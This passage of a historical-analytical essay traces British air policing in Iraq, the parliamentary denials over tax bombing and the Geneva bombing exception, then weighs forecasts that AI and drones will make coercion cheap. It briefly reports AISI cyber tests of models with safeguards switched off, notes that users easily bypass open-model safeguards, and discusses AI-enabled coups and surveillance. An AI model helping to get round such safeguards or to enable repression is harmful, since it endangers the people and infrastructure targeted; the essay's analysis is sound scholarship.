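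The army's record is a good reason to doubt its motives, and the RAF compares better with a punitive column because of it, but the objection could still be right. If it was wrong for soldiers to burn a family's winter food, it was also wrong for airmen. Cavan also went further than the army's interests required, since he wanted an international inquiry into bombing everywhere, including between great powers.

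### Charlton's resignation

Air Commodore Lionel Charlton had no such interest, since he belonged to the RAF, whose future depended partly on the success of air control. As chief staff officer in Iraq, he was well placed to know what it involved. Air of Authority, an online history of RAF organisation, records that he fought on for nine hours with a severe wound in the Boer War, and that during the First World War he tried to stop the RAF's predecessor from sending undertrained pilots to the front. He blocked three postings, but Trenchard overruled him within half an hour.

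Charlton took up his post in Iraq in February 1923. Within months he had openly criticised the bombing of villages and felt he had to resign. Airminded's *21st century Charlton?* (2005) notes that his objection to the casual bombing of Iraqi civilians was moral, not legal.

Back in Britain, Charlton waited for Trenchard to send for him. When no summons came, he asked for an interview to discuss his reasons for resigning. Trenchard told him that he had accepted the resignation and there was nothing more to say. Charlton asked whether there would be an official inquiry. "An inquiry into what?" Trenchard replied. "Your conscience? Certainly not."

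The RAF formally moved Charlton out of the Iraq command on 24 September 1923, about two months before its aircraft began bombing Samawah. It kept him away from Iraq and put him on half pay for a time, but in March 1924 it gave him command of a group, and he stayed in the service until he retired at his own request in 1928. Airminded considers his career effectively over from the time he resigned. The RAF's mild treatment of him was convenient for Trenchard, because a court martial or an inquiry would have brought Charlton's evidence into the open, as Charlton had hoped. The public heard nothing about it.

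## How Parliament, the press and the League of Nations oversaw it

No one outside the RAF heard Charlton's objections, so outsiders had to learn about the bombing from newspapers or by questioning ministers. MPs began asking about it in earnest in November 1922. Ten years later, delegates at a disarmament conference in Geneva tried to ban all bombing, but Britain asked for an exception.

### Fewer reasons to object

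A government that uses force usually faces restraints at home: soldiers die, taxes rise, conscripts want to leave, newspapers report what goes wrong, and politicians have to defend the policy in debate. Air policing weakened most of these restraints. According to Hansard (1923), the RAF carried out nine punitive expeditions in Iraq in the year to 28 March 1923 and lost three officers. Its airmen were volunteers, unlike the conscripts who had been eager to leave in 1919. The yearly cost of Iraq had fallen steeply. Officials there restricted travel and censored the press, but ministers still had to answer questions in the Commons.

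Satia argues that the scheme's cheapness was "explicitly intended to elude the democratic check of taxpayers". The Toynbee Prize Foundation (2018), introducing an interview with her, summarises her wider argument that Britain turned to covert rule in the Middle East as mass democracy emerged at home and the public grew suspicious of empire. She notes that some critics at the time thought no government since the Stuart kings had escaped Parliament's control to such an extent.

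This motive is hard to distinguish from ordinary economy, because a government that spent less in Iraq was doing what taxpayers wanted. Parliament also kept control of the money. In March 1923 the government needed another £813,000 for the Middle East, including £350,000 for defence. Hansard's *Middle Eastern Services* (1923) records the debate, in which the Liberal MP William Pringle demanded to know about Iraq's railways, its deported politicians and its long-promised elected assembly.

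But Pringle said he would not go into the bombing, and ministers had refused to tell him how many local troops Britain and King Faisal each had, saying that disclosure was against the public interest. Hansard (1924) shows that William Leach gave the same reason in July 1924 for not saying how many aeroplanes were in Iraq, although he had told the House in March that there were eight squadrons. Satia's claim about intention is uncertain, but she is right about the effect. Whatever the aircraft were doing in Iraq, an MP who objected to spending £20 million a year there had much less to complain about at £4 million.

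Some newspapers still objected to air policing despite its low cost. Sluglett writes that the Harmsworth and Beaverbrook papers, which wanted Britain out of the Middle East, cited the bombing of 1923 and 1924 as another reason to "Quit Mesopotamia".

### Whether Britain bombed people for taxes

In November 1922 newspapers reported that air raids were the usual way of collecting taxes in Mesopotamia. On 27 November Captain Reginald Berkeley asked the prime minister whether this was true and, if he could not give a full account, whether he would order an inquiry. William Ormsby-Gore, the junior colonial minister, replied that there was "no foundation for any suggestion" that aircraft attacked people to enforce taxes or punish non-payment. According to Hansard (1922), he said that aircraft attacked only in response to "open and armed defiance of the administration", or to attacks on the police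 that would otherwise have required a ground expedition.

Ormsby-Gore also told the House that casualties had been few. The next day Joseph Kenworthy asked whether the government had any record of the number of raids. According to Hansard, Ormsby-Gore answered, "There is no such record that I have been able to obtain," and said he had asked for statistics.

The government made four more statements on the subject in February and March 1923 and sent the High Commissioner explicit instructions about it on 23 February. That autumn a British inspector recommended punishing the tribes around Samawah for unpaid taxes, and the RAF bombed them after their sheikhs failed to provide guarantees of good behaviour.

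Officials knew they must not bomb people over taxes, since the Interior Ministry had warned the inspector not to make revenue "the main condition", though this left him free to make it a lesser one. According to an official letter quoted by Sluglett, Lord Curzon, Foreign Secretary until January 1924, saw no real difference between bombing people for not paying taxes and bombing them for not appearing "when summoned to explain non-payment of taxes".

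Samawah did not meet Ormsby-Gore's test of "open and armed defiance" either. In his report, the air commander called the tribes "continually lawless and disobedient", but he also admitted that officials had wanted an act of insubordination to punish. In London, the Deputy Chief of the Air Staff warned in a minute that the report might harm the government as well as the air force if it reached "undesirable people". They might conclude that Britain had provoked a quarrel with the tribes when "no definite claim could be fixed on these people", the country was quiet and political officers could travel there. He advised leaving out certain passages before the report went to other departments.

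The Colonial Office answered to Parliament for Iraq. On 14 February 1924 its new Labour minister, James Thomas, told the Commons that aircraft had not dropped bombs to collect taxes, and that he was satisfied that officials had strictly carried out the instructions of the previous February (Hansard 1924). Four days later he repeated the denial and assured another MP that London received a full statement whenever officials authorised the use of aircraft against tribes (Hansard 1924). The Commons heard the denial again on 13 March (Hansard 1924).

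Thomas may have believed what he said. Sluglett does not say whether the Air Staff made the cuts, but if it did, the Colonial Office may never have seen the most damaging evidence. The denials were also narrowly defensible, since the official reason for bombing Samawah was disobedience. But they gave the House a false picture, because the dispute had begun with unpaid taxes. Within weeks of the operation, John Glubb had told Air Headquarters that the association between punishment and taxes "cannot be avoided".

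Samawah shows that officials could bomb people in a dispute over taxes while ministers truthfully reported that the orders gave another reason. It does not prove the newspapers' claim that bombing was the usual way of collecting taxes. The incidents Leach described to Parliament in 1924 included the killing of policemen and a chief's revolt.

### Labour in office

In November 1922, when Labour was in opposition, Leach himself had asked for a list of every occasion since 1918 on which British bombers had attacked people with whom the country was not officially at war. He wanted to know the purpose of each attack, the damage, the numbers killed and wounded, and the cost. Hansard (1922) shows that Samuel Hoare, the air minister, referred him to Ormsby-Gore's answer, which contained no such figures.

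Labour formed its first government in January 1924, and Leach became the junior air minister, which put him in a good position to compile the list himself. Instead, when he introduced the air force's budget on 11 March, only about three months after the bombing of Samawah, he told the Commons that the officers in Iraq were "not engaged in shedding the blood of defenceless natives". Kenworthy complained that Leach had said nothing about the alleged tax-gathering. Leach thought this unnecessary because the House had already discussed it so often. Kenworthy replied, "It has not been discussed under this Government," and Pringle added, "Then the last Government were right" (Hansard, 1924).

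Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, had promised in February to consider the policy carefully. He said Britain had obligations under the mandate but did not want to stay longer than it took to set the Arab government on its feet (Hansard, 1924). On 30 June Hoare, now in opposition, asked Leach whether he was not carrying out exactly the policy that Labour MPs had attacked. Leach replied that he had consulted the military and air headquarters in Iraq and "cannot honestly say that we have made any change" (Hansard, 1924).

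In the same exchange Kenworthy asked what Leach meant by "slight air action". Leach replied, "Possibly one aeroplane not dropping any bombs, but merely warning notices," but then admitted he could not say there had been no bombing. George Lansbury, a Labour MP, asked whether Britain was teaching Iraqis "the blessings of the Sermon on the Mount". The government was also bombing outside Iraq. On 25 and 28 May aircraft had attacked two Mahsud villages in Waziristan with bombs and machine guns, after three of four sections of the tribe had accepted the government's terms and the fourth had not.

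Leach tried to justify the bombing in Iraq by describing a raid in which tribesmen from across the border had killed 146 men and 127 women and children. Lansbury objected that the raid had happened hundreds of miles from anywhere the RAF had bombed in the previous five months. When Lansbury asked about it again a week later, Leach conceded that the RAF had never bombed the tribe responsible (Hansard, 1924).

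In September Leach was more candid with his local party. According to a report reprinted by The Irish News, he said that Labour disliked using aircraft "for civilising purposes", but that Britain could not leave while the mandate lasted, and aircraft were cheaper and spared British lives. By then it would have been hard to go back to soldiers, because the garrison had shrunk from nine battalions to four in nine months, as Leach had told the Commons in March. A government that wanted to give up bombing would have had to find money for more troops, accept less control over Iraq, or leave.

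### What the questions achieved

In July Lansbury had called for a White Paper, an official statement to Parliament, giving "full particulars of why and where bombing has taken place". The White Paper of August 1924 was more of a general defence. Sluglett says it set out when officials could ask for aircraft and whose approval they needed, said bombing was a last resort, and dismissed the alternatives as unwieldy and expensive. In his view, it was apparently meant as a blanket answer to the critics.

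Parliamentary pressure produced clearer rules. Leach said that Labour had laid down four conditions: the Iraqi authorities had to ask for the aircraft, the High Commissioner had to examine the case personally, the air commander had to look into the facts, and the RAF had to give a warning notice. These were largely existing practice. Ormsby-Gore had told the Commons in 1922 that the RAF acted at the request of the Arab government and "habitually" warned people first, and Salmond had described a similar chain of approval in 1923. But now that the practice was set out as conditions, MPs could hold the government to it.

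Leach claimed that the RAF had "rigidly observed" the conditions. But in July he had told Parliament that, of the five bombings under Labour, four came after at least two days' notice and one came without warning, after tribesmen had killed a police officer and three policemen (Hansard, 1924). Either the rule was newer than that raid or he was overstating how well the RAF kept it.

The questions also made the government count its raids. Ormsby-Gore had no total in November 1922, but by the following April Hoare could give one for the year. He still could not say how many tribespeople had died, and Lansbury used the occasion to call the bombing "Hunnish and barbarous". Hoare's successors could not give a death toll either.

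Some of this oversight may have saved lives. Thomas's warning to the High Commissioner about having to defend heavy casualties in Parliament gave officials in Baghdad a reason to avoid another Samawah. Labour claimed that its own five bombings had killed nobody, but that claim is unchecked and so is only weak evidence that officials did avoid one.

On taxes, parliamentary scrutiny mostly changed how officials described their reasons for bombing. In its letter about Samawah, the Interior Ministry told the inspector how to avoid an embarrassing reason for bombing, but did not tell him to leave the tribes alone. MPs could not find this out because they depended on ministers, who depended on reports from the people who had ordered and carried out the raids.

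### The exception at Geneva

The World Disarmament Conference, which the League of Nations convened in February 1932, could have ended air policing. Afghanistan, whose capital the RAF had bombed in 1919, proposed abolishing bombers and banning aerial bombing, according to a League of Nations (1932) summary of the delegations' suggestions.

On 23 July 1932 the conference adopted a resolution with two bans. One absolutely prohibited air attacks on civilians. The other abolished all bombing "as between the contracting parties", if governments could agree how to enforce the ban. They would have to limit the number and type of military aircraft and put civil aviation under international control, because a country without bombers might otherwise convert its airliners. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga (1932), in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, warned that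 protection for civilians would be "purely theoretical" unless governments confined bombing to military targets or gave it up. He hoped they would abolish it "without any invalidating reservations".

The first ban might have stopped Britain from bombing the Mohmands, which helps explain why the High Commissioner in Iraq argued that year that tribes did not have a "civilian population" in the European sense. The second may not have, since the Mohmands had not signed anything.

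Britain set out its reservation in a White Paper in November 1932. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933), which the British delegation submitted on 16 March, would have required governments to give up all aerial bombing, with the reservation in brackets, "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". MacDonald, who had led the Labour government of 1924, was prime minister again and headed a mainly Conservative coalition.

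This part of the draft passed its first reading on 27 May, but the exception "produced a storm", according to the New Zealand Herald's *Aerial Bombing* (1933). Delegates asked sarcastically whether governments meant to reserve bombing for their own citizens, and why remote regions should enjoy the fruits of civilisation when people nearer the capital could not. Wellington Koo of China recalled what his country had suffered from foreign air raids. The American delegate, Hugh Wilson, said people were coming to see bombing as a crime and any exception would weaken the moral force of a ban.

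Anthony Eden answered for Britain with the familiar arguments that bombing unruly tribes took fewer troops and caused fewer casualties, and that a warning was usually enough. He offered to name the regions involved. He said he doubted that Iraq, which had become independent the previous October, would give up the option of bombing.

The government also faced criticism in the Commons. On 30 May, Lansbury, who now led the Labour Party, asked whether it would reconsider if its attitude threatened to wreck the conference. Stanley Baldwin refused to discuss "so hypothetical a question" and said the House could not expect the government to change a carefully considered policy because people objected to it. Lansbury complained that MPs had to learn from the newspapers what British spokesmen were saying at Geneva (Hansard, 1933).

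In June the Conservative MP Vyvyan Adams said that people throughout the country viewed the exception with repugnance and apprehension. Wing Commander James, a former airman, supported the bombing but doubted whether "police" was the right word for attacks on territories "which we neither administer nor police". He suggested "preventive bombing", which described much of what happened beyond the Indian border more accurately. In the same exchange, recorded in Hansard (1933), Robert Bernays pointed out that Germany had just announced plans to build police aeroplanes.

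Outside Parliament, *Aerial Armament*, a New Zealand editorial in Papers Past, also defended the exception, arguing that foreigners who did not bear "the white man's burden" had misunderstood a well-meant proposal. Eden told a deputation of protesters in July that Britain had special responsibilities in certain areas, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Bombs from the Air* (1933), and the government kept the exception.

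### Whether Britain wrecked the ban

Lord Londonderry, the air minister, gave critics their best evidence in May 1935, when he told the Lords that he had had "the utmost difficulty" in preserving the bomber, amid public outcry, "even on the frontiers of the Middle East and India". He also called the bomber the weapon to which the air force "owes its separate existence" (Hansard, 1935). A ban with an exception for policing would have let the RAF keep some bombers and trained crews, which it could also have used in a war. Bernays's question showed how other countries might claim the same privilege, and Wilson had made clear that the exception weakened the American case for a ban.

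But the conference had larger problems. Governments had made the ban depend on controlling civil aviation, and never agreed how to control it. The conference's Air Commission last met on 17 March 1933, according to Hansard (1936), one day after Britain submitted its draft and ten weeks before the dispute over police bombing in May. That dispute therefore cannot explain why the commission stopped meeting, although Britain had announced its reservation some months earlier.

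Germany was another obstacle. The draft allowed Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States 500 military aeroplanes each, but it gave no allowance to Germany, which the 1919 peace treaty had barred from having an air force. Hitler's government walked out of the conference in October 1933, and Britain decided to resume expanding its home air defences. France was also reluctant. The Auckland Star reported that the American delegate Norman Davis was trying to persuade the French premier to modify his position on the weekend of the May debate.

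A later attempt suggests that the exception mattered less than these disputes. In 1934 Arthur Henderson, the conference's president, took a new plan to the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou. According to Time, it still allowed police bombing on remote frontiers, such as in north-west India and Morocco, much of which France ruled. France would have benefited from the exception, but Barthou was unimpressed. Hansard (1935) records that in June 1935 Eden saw no useful purpose in pressing for more talks.

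Britain's reservation therefore made the ban harder to defend, but probably did not wreck it. Dropping the reservation would not have settled how to control airliners, satisfied Germany or reassured France. But if the ban had then succeeded, it would have protected the Mohmands as well as London. The draft convention left the RAF free to bomb the Mohmands, and it was doing so again within three months of the debate.

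## Why some forecasters expect AI to make coercion cheap and free of casualties

Britain insisted on its exception for police bombing because aircraft let it punish distant people while using few troops and suffering hardly any losses. Several forecasters now expect AI to give governments the same advantage on a much larger scale. Most of them are warning about this prospect, unlike Trenchard, who recommended his method to Parliament.

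Some forecasters expect autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, to replace soldiers abroad. Others expect governments to coerce one another by cyberattack, or to police their own people with automated surveillance. The boldest forecast is that one country will get so far ahead in AI that its rivals give in without a fight. The forecasters write more about power than about casualties, but if machines do the fighting, the side that owns them has few soldiers there to lose.

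### Armies of drones

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. A powerful AI would control each drone locally, and a still more powerful one would coordinate them across the world. He thought this "could be an unbeatable army", able to defeat any other military and to suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. AI would also do the research that made one country's drones harder to jam and quicker to manufacture than another's.

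Amodei thought that "powerful AI" might arrive within one to two years, according to Fortune (2026). He predicted that by about 2027, computing clusters would be large enough to run millions of copies of an AI, each working at superhuman speed. He compared this to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if progress continued at its exponential rate, "which is not certain". These predictions are about software. Someone would still have to build the drones, and Amodei acknowledged that those used in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous.

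Amodei worried most about obedience. A general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it, and some may refuse. In March 2026, Amodei warned that a single person might command a huge drone army with no one in it who could question an unlawful order (Business Today, 2026). He feared that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", but he did not want democracies to give up such weapons, because he thought they might need them to defend Ukraine or Taiwan.

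The American military is already trying to buy some of this technology. According to the trade publication DroneXL (2026), SpaceX is competing in a secret Pentagon challenge to build swarms of autonomous drones that respond to voice commands. A US Army programme called Purpose Built Attritable Systems aims to acquire large numbers of drones ("attritable" means cheap enough to lose). These programmes are good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but they don't show that the swarms will work or that they will let it do without soldiers.

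### Cyberattack as coercion at a distance

A government could also try to coerce another without sending anything across the border. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) lists an AI-enabled cyberweapon among the inventions that might give one state sweeping power over others. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. The cyberweapon they describe would suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid and water supply. They note that damaged transformers can take years to replace.

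These forecasters thought the attacker would have the advantage. Power and water companies often run old software that they cannot easily switch off to repair, so known flaws sometimes remain for years. The defender has to find and fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Attacks on these systems now take highly skilled people, but AI could do much of their work.

The attacks could be very cheap to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into its hardest network in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429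 for GPT-6 Astra.

Like Trenchard's 23,000 rupees for the Mohmand operation of 1927, $168 is the price of one operation, and it leaves out most of what a government would have to pay for. Developing the model costs far more than running it. A government would also need to choose its targets, keep its access to them until it was ready to act, and prepare for retaliation.

Breaking into a network also doesn't by itself make its owner obey. Hendrycks and his co-authors noted that AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace, which might tempt governments to launch them. Anonymity helps a saboteur, but it's a problem for anyone making a demand, because victims can't give in to an attacker they can't identify. An attacker that admits responsibility shows the victim whom to retaliate against, and one that proves its threat is real by showing how it got in allows the victim to repair the flaw. A government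 could avoid some of these problems by switching off one city's power and threatening the next, but it would have to be confident that its other routes in would stay open.

### Policing a state's own people

The third forecast concerns what governments do at home. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments look after their citizens largely because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs people to run his police. The paper compared a government that no longer needed its citizens to one that lives on oil revenue, which can ignore people it doesn't tax.

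Kulveit and colleagues described two ways the police and army restrain a government. If it does too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or together. Automation would weaken both restraints. AI surveillance might also let the government predict a protest and shut it down before it became large enough to matter, which would remove the threat of revolution.

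This could happen without any ruler planning it. Some forecasters expect governments to adopt AI because it is cheaper than officials, because it doesn't take bribes or build its own power base, and because rival countries are adopting it. The result might look benevolent for a time, with less crime and better public services. Citizens might keep voting while their votes mattered less and less.

Amodei made a similar argument a year later. He wrote that autocracies today are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because people are often unwilling to be as inhumane as their rulers would like. He thought powerful AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government. He also worried about democracies, suggesting that it might be legal for the United States government to record every conversation in public places, and that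 AI could then transcribe them and work out who was loyal. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied the same reasoning to coups. Coups have always required many people to cooperate, but a small group might not need that cooperation if its AI systems could replace those people.

The best argument that AI would change repression in kind is that governments would no longer depend on people who can refuse orders, though people can easily overrate how much refusal achieves now. Lionel Charlton's resignation did not stop the bombing in Iraq. Refusal restrains a government when many people refuse together, as when an army won't fire on a crowd. That is rare, but rulers have to allow for it, and they wouldn't have to if they had machines that reliably obeyed.

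These forecasts also depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, explicitly or implicitly. If AI could do most of a police force's work but still needed human officers for the hardest part, those officers would keep some of their power to refuse.

### A lead too large to resist

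Hendrycks and colleagues described two degrees of superiority. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others by conventional means but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. One with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise those weapons too, for instance by locating every missile submarine or building a missile defence that worked, and could then decide its rivals' fate.

AI could produce such a lead quickly if it took over AI research. In the paper's scenario, a single AI does world-class research at a hundred times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. If the copies together made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take one year. A country that began a few months ahead might then finish many years ahead. It would also lead in every kind of weapon, because the same AI could design them all. The paper suggested that this country might overwhelm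 others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and Amodei compared such a conflict to "a war between humans and mice".

But Hendrycks and colleagues expected rivals to act before this happened. A country that saw another approaching a monopoly would have strong reason to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. They noted that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They thought that AI projects were fairly easy to sabotage and that the threat of sabotage already deterred countries from trying for a monopoly. They called this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

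If they are right, an attempt to win without fighting could start a war. Amodei was less sure that anyone would act in time. He thought a country with powerful AI might be able to take over others by surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He also doubted that nuclear deterrence would hold against an opponent that could find submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches, though he acknowledged that it might.

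The disagreement is mainly about whether rivals would notice the lead while they could still respond. A large data centre is hard to hide, which favours Hendrycks and colleagues, but it is much harder to see what the AI inside can do. The comparison with the Aztecs barely supports the idea of a bloodless victory, because Cortés needed a long siege and many thousands of local allies to take their capital.

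### The shared reasoning

All of these forecasts rely on the same calculation. A government uses force when what it expects to gain is worth more than what it expects to pay:

p × G > M + H + P

Here G is the value to the government of getting its way, and p is the probability that force will achieve this. M is the material cost, H is the government's own casualties, and P is the political damage, such as protests at home, lost allies or soldiers who refuse orders. Autonomous weapons would mainly reduce H, and cyberattack would reduce both M and H. Automated policing would reduce P, because it would leave nobody to refuse orders. A very large lead in AI would raise p almost to one.

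In an example with invented numbers, a government is considering an intervention that it values at 100 and that has a 60 per cent chance of success.

| (invented numbers) | With soldiers | With machines |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (p × G) | 60 | 60 |
| Material cost (M) | 30 | 30 |
| Own casualties (H) | 25 | 0 |
| Political cost (P) | 15 | 10 |
| Total cost | 70 | 40 |
| Decision | Don't intervene | Intervene |

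In this example, the government's decision changes only because its own people no longer die, which also makes the intervention less unpopular. The machines are no cheaper to buy or run than the soldiers, and no better at the job. The government would intervene even if they were somewhat worse, as long as their chance of success stayed above 40 per cent.

Suppose the government has ten such disputes. Two are worth 150 to it and eight are worth 80. With soldiers it would fight over only the two important ones, at a total cost of 140. With machines it would fight over all ten, at a total cost of 400. If each intervention kills ten people on the other side, the number of deaths there rises from 20 to 100. The government still considers itself better off, because it doesn't count those deaths unless they cause it political trouble. Britain's 1928 campaign at Aden was probably one of these extra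 interventions.

The calculation also leaves out the other side's choices. An opponent who knows that the government is now willing to attack may give in beforehand, so cheaper force could mean less fighting. In the example, if all ten opponents yielded to a threat, nobody would die. Trenchard claimed that this usually happened. An opponent might also find a way to retaliate. If that added 30 to the government's costs, the total would return to 70 and the government would leave the dispute alone.

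### Whether cheap threats are believed

Political scientists disagree about whether an opponent would give in to a threat that costs little to carry out. The traditional view, which owes a lot to the economist Thomas Schelling, is that a threat is convincing only if making it involves some cost or risk. A government that moves 50,000 soldiers to a border spends money and risks war. A bluffing government would hesitate to do that, so the move is evidence that the threat is serious.

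The political scientist Dianne Chamberlain argued that the United States had weakened its own threats by making force so cheap for itself, with drones, private contractors and allies who did the fighting. A target might conclude that America didn't care enough to send more than a few drones, and decide to wait.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, suggested in an essay on deterrence that cheap signals from drones might coerce people better than costly "boots on the ground" (Zegart 2014). She developed the argument in *Cheap fights, credible threats*, where she gave three reasons. A government can keep drones flying through a long conflict. Drones make precise punishment more certain, which can affect an adversary's state of mind. They also change the relative costs of war, so that the attacker can continue when the target can't.

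Her point about long conflicts is clearest from the target's side. The target may doubt a threat to invade because an invasion would hurt the invader so badly. People who expect the invader's voters to tire of losing soldiers have good reason to hold out, but they lose that reason if no soldiers die. Trenchard's Air Staff had the same idea in 1920 when they wrote of bombing that could continue week after week.

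Zegart also surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that they considered costly signals less credible than the theory assumes. The result is a reason not to treat the theory as settled, although answering a questionnaire is different from having to decide, as a leader, whether to give in.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether the government will attack at all, and its threat is more believable if attacking requires little sacrifice. The other is how much the government would suffer before it stopped, which an attack requiring little sacrifice doesn't show. This second question matters only if the target can make the government suffer, so Zegart's argument is strongest in the case she had in mind. According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, that case was countries with armed drones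 confronting countries and groups without them.

A target of coercion needs some assurance that giving in will end the punishment. In a 2021 article on drones and terrorism, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto agreed that armed drones are very good at increasing the harm a target suffers for resisting. But they thought that constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make it harder for the attacker to communicate clearly, seem committed and promise restraint. They concluded that drones are "poor instruments of coercion in counterterrorism".

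I think restraint is the hardest problem for Zegart's argument. If an attacker loses almost nothing by striking, it gains almost nothing by stopping, so its target has little reason to believe a promise to stop. Autonomous weapons would probably strengthen both her argument and this objection, because an attacker using them would lose less by carrying out a threat or by breaking a promise.

### If cheap weapons spread

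The opposing forecast is that weapons cheap enough for a government to use freely will soon be cheap enough for its opponents to buy. The forecasts described so far depend on only one side having them. The Strategy Bridge's *The Strategic Implications of Non-State #WarBots* (2017) described small armed drones that had nearly stalled the offensive to retake Mosul, in Iraq, and had forced American troops to watch for attack from the air for the first time in decades. DroneXL reports that a Mexican cartel now uses drones and AI tools too. When Zegart's study came out, nine countries had used armed drones in combat and at least 20 more were developing them, according to Stanford News's article about her work.

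AI models spread even faster than drones, because anyone can copy them once a developer publishes them. AISI found that these open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. The open models were also much cheaper to run, and users could easily bypass their safeguards. But AISI cautioned that these results don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

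If the gap stays that short, a government that used better AI to coerce others would have less than a year before some of them had something similar. This may not make anyone safer. AISI warned that it leaves defenders less time to prepare, and Hendrycks and colleagues would expect attackers to keep their advantage. Amodei was more hopeful about computer networks, where he thought defence might at least keep pace with attack if people invested in it. Even without a good defence, a weaker country may be able to resist coercion if it can do expensive damage in return, and a rich country with a computerised power grid has plenty to lose. Retaliation of this kind brought the cost back to 70 in the invented example.

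Amodei answered that people could counter drones with drones only if they had comparably powerful AI. He feared that the leader in AI might pull further ahead, because each generation of AI can help build the next. The figures on open models are evidence against this so far, but they measure only hacking and cover a period before AI had taken over much of the research.

The spread of weapons also gives people much less protection against their own government. Amodei pointed out that several great powers might each have powerful AI, and so be unable to conquer one another, yet continue to repress their own populations. Another country can build its own drones and data centres, but citizens under constant surveillance would find that far harder, and their government would probably notice them trying.

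## What drones and AI-assisted targeting have done to the cost of using force

The forecasters expect AI to let governments spend less money, lose fewer of their own soldiers and face less political trouble when they use force. Two American bombing campaigns, against the Houthis in Yemen in 2025 and against Iran in 2026, provide evidence on all three. Neither campaign tested autonomous weapons. Crewed aircraft and conventional missiles did most of the bombing, and the AI used against Iran proposed targets for people to approve. The war in Ukraine shows what happens when both sides have cheap drones.

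### What the two campaigns cost

The Houthis, an armed movement that rules northern Yemen with Iranian support, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023 in response to Israel's war in Gaza. On 15 March 2025 the United States began Operation Rough Rider, in which it struck more than 1,000 targets in 52 days. The first month alone cost $1 billion, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that lawmakers used the same figure for the whole operation, while other estimates come to nearly $2 billion. Bilmes (2025) estimates that American operations against the Houthis and in the wider region cost $2.76–4.95 billion for the fiscal year. As with the RAF in Iraq, the total depends heavily on which forces one includes.

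The Houthis could fight much more cheaply than the Americans, whose ships often fired missiles costing $1–2 million to stop weapons worth $10,000 to $20,000. But this disadvantage was not permanent. By June 2025 General Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the region, cited a $25,000 munition that destroyed drones worth $50,000 to $100,000.

The Iran campaign was far more expensive. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 13,000 targets before a ceasefire in April. *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the campaign cost the Pentagon about $40 billion, or roughly $3 million per target. The Pentagon's estimate in May was $29 billion, but *Epic Fury's Epic Cost* (Gordon 2026) reports that officials called it incomplete. It left out damage to American bases, which CSIS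 puts at $4–9.4 billion.

Munitions made up $26.1 billion of the CSIS total, including the interceptors that American forces fired at Iranian missiles and drones. The first six days reportedly cost $11.3 billion. In the first days, the Americans relied on long-range missiles such as the Tomahawk, at $2.6 million each. After destroying much of Iran's air defence, they could fly closer and drop guided bombs that delivered the same 1,000-pound payload for about $100,000.

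AI saved money mainly on the work of choosing targets. The Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, for this work in Iran. According to an opinion article in Rudaw, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that planning strikes on a thousand sites in 2003 took 50 to 100 analysts six months, and that one person could now do it far faster. Sankar was promoting his own product, but if he is right and each analyst cost $200,000 a year, the saving would be at most $10 million. Hitting those thousand targets would cost $100 million with the cheaper bombs and $2.6 billion with Tomahawks. AI will make force much cheaper only if the weapons become cheaper too. The American military has developed a low-cost copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone, but CSIS says it was not yet in serial production.

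CSIS counted only spending beyond the existing budget, so it left out most of the pay and running costs of ships and aircraft that Congress had already funded. Its $40 billion figure also excludes what the American public paid in higher fuel prices because of the war, which a Brown University project estimated at another $40 billion. CSIS thought that estimate looked accurate. If so, the disruption of oil supplies roughly doubled the American bill without Iran having to win an air battle.

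### Who died

CSIS counted 13 American deaths in the first phase of the war, out of about 70,000 service members who took part. It put deaths among America's partners at about 40 in Israel and at least 30 in the Gulf states, and cited reports of 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran. These figures support the forecast that technology can protect the side that has it, though most of that protection came from air superiority, interceptors and evacuating bases, which relied little on AI.

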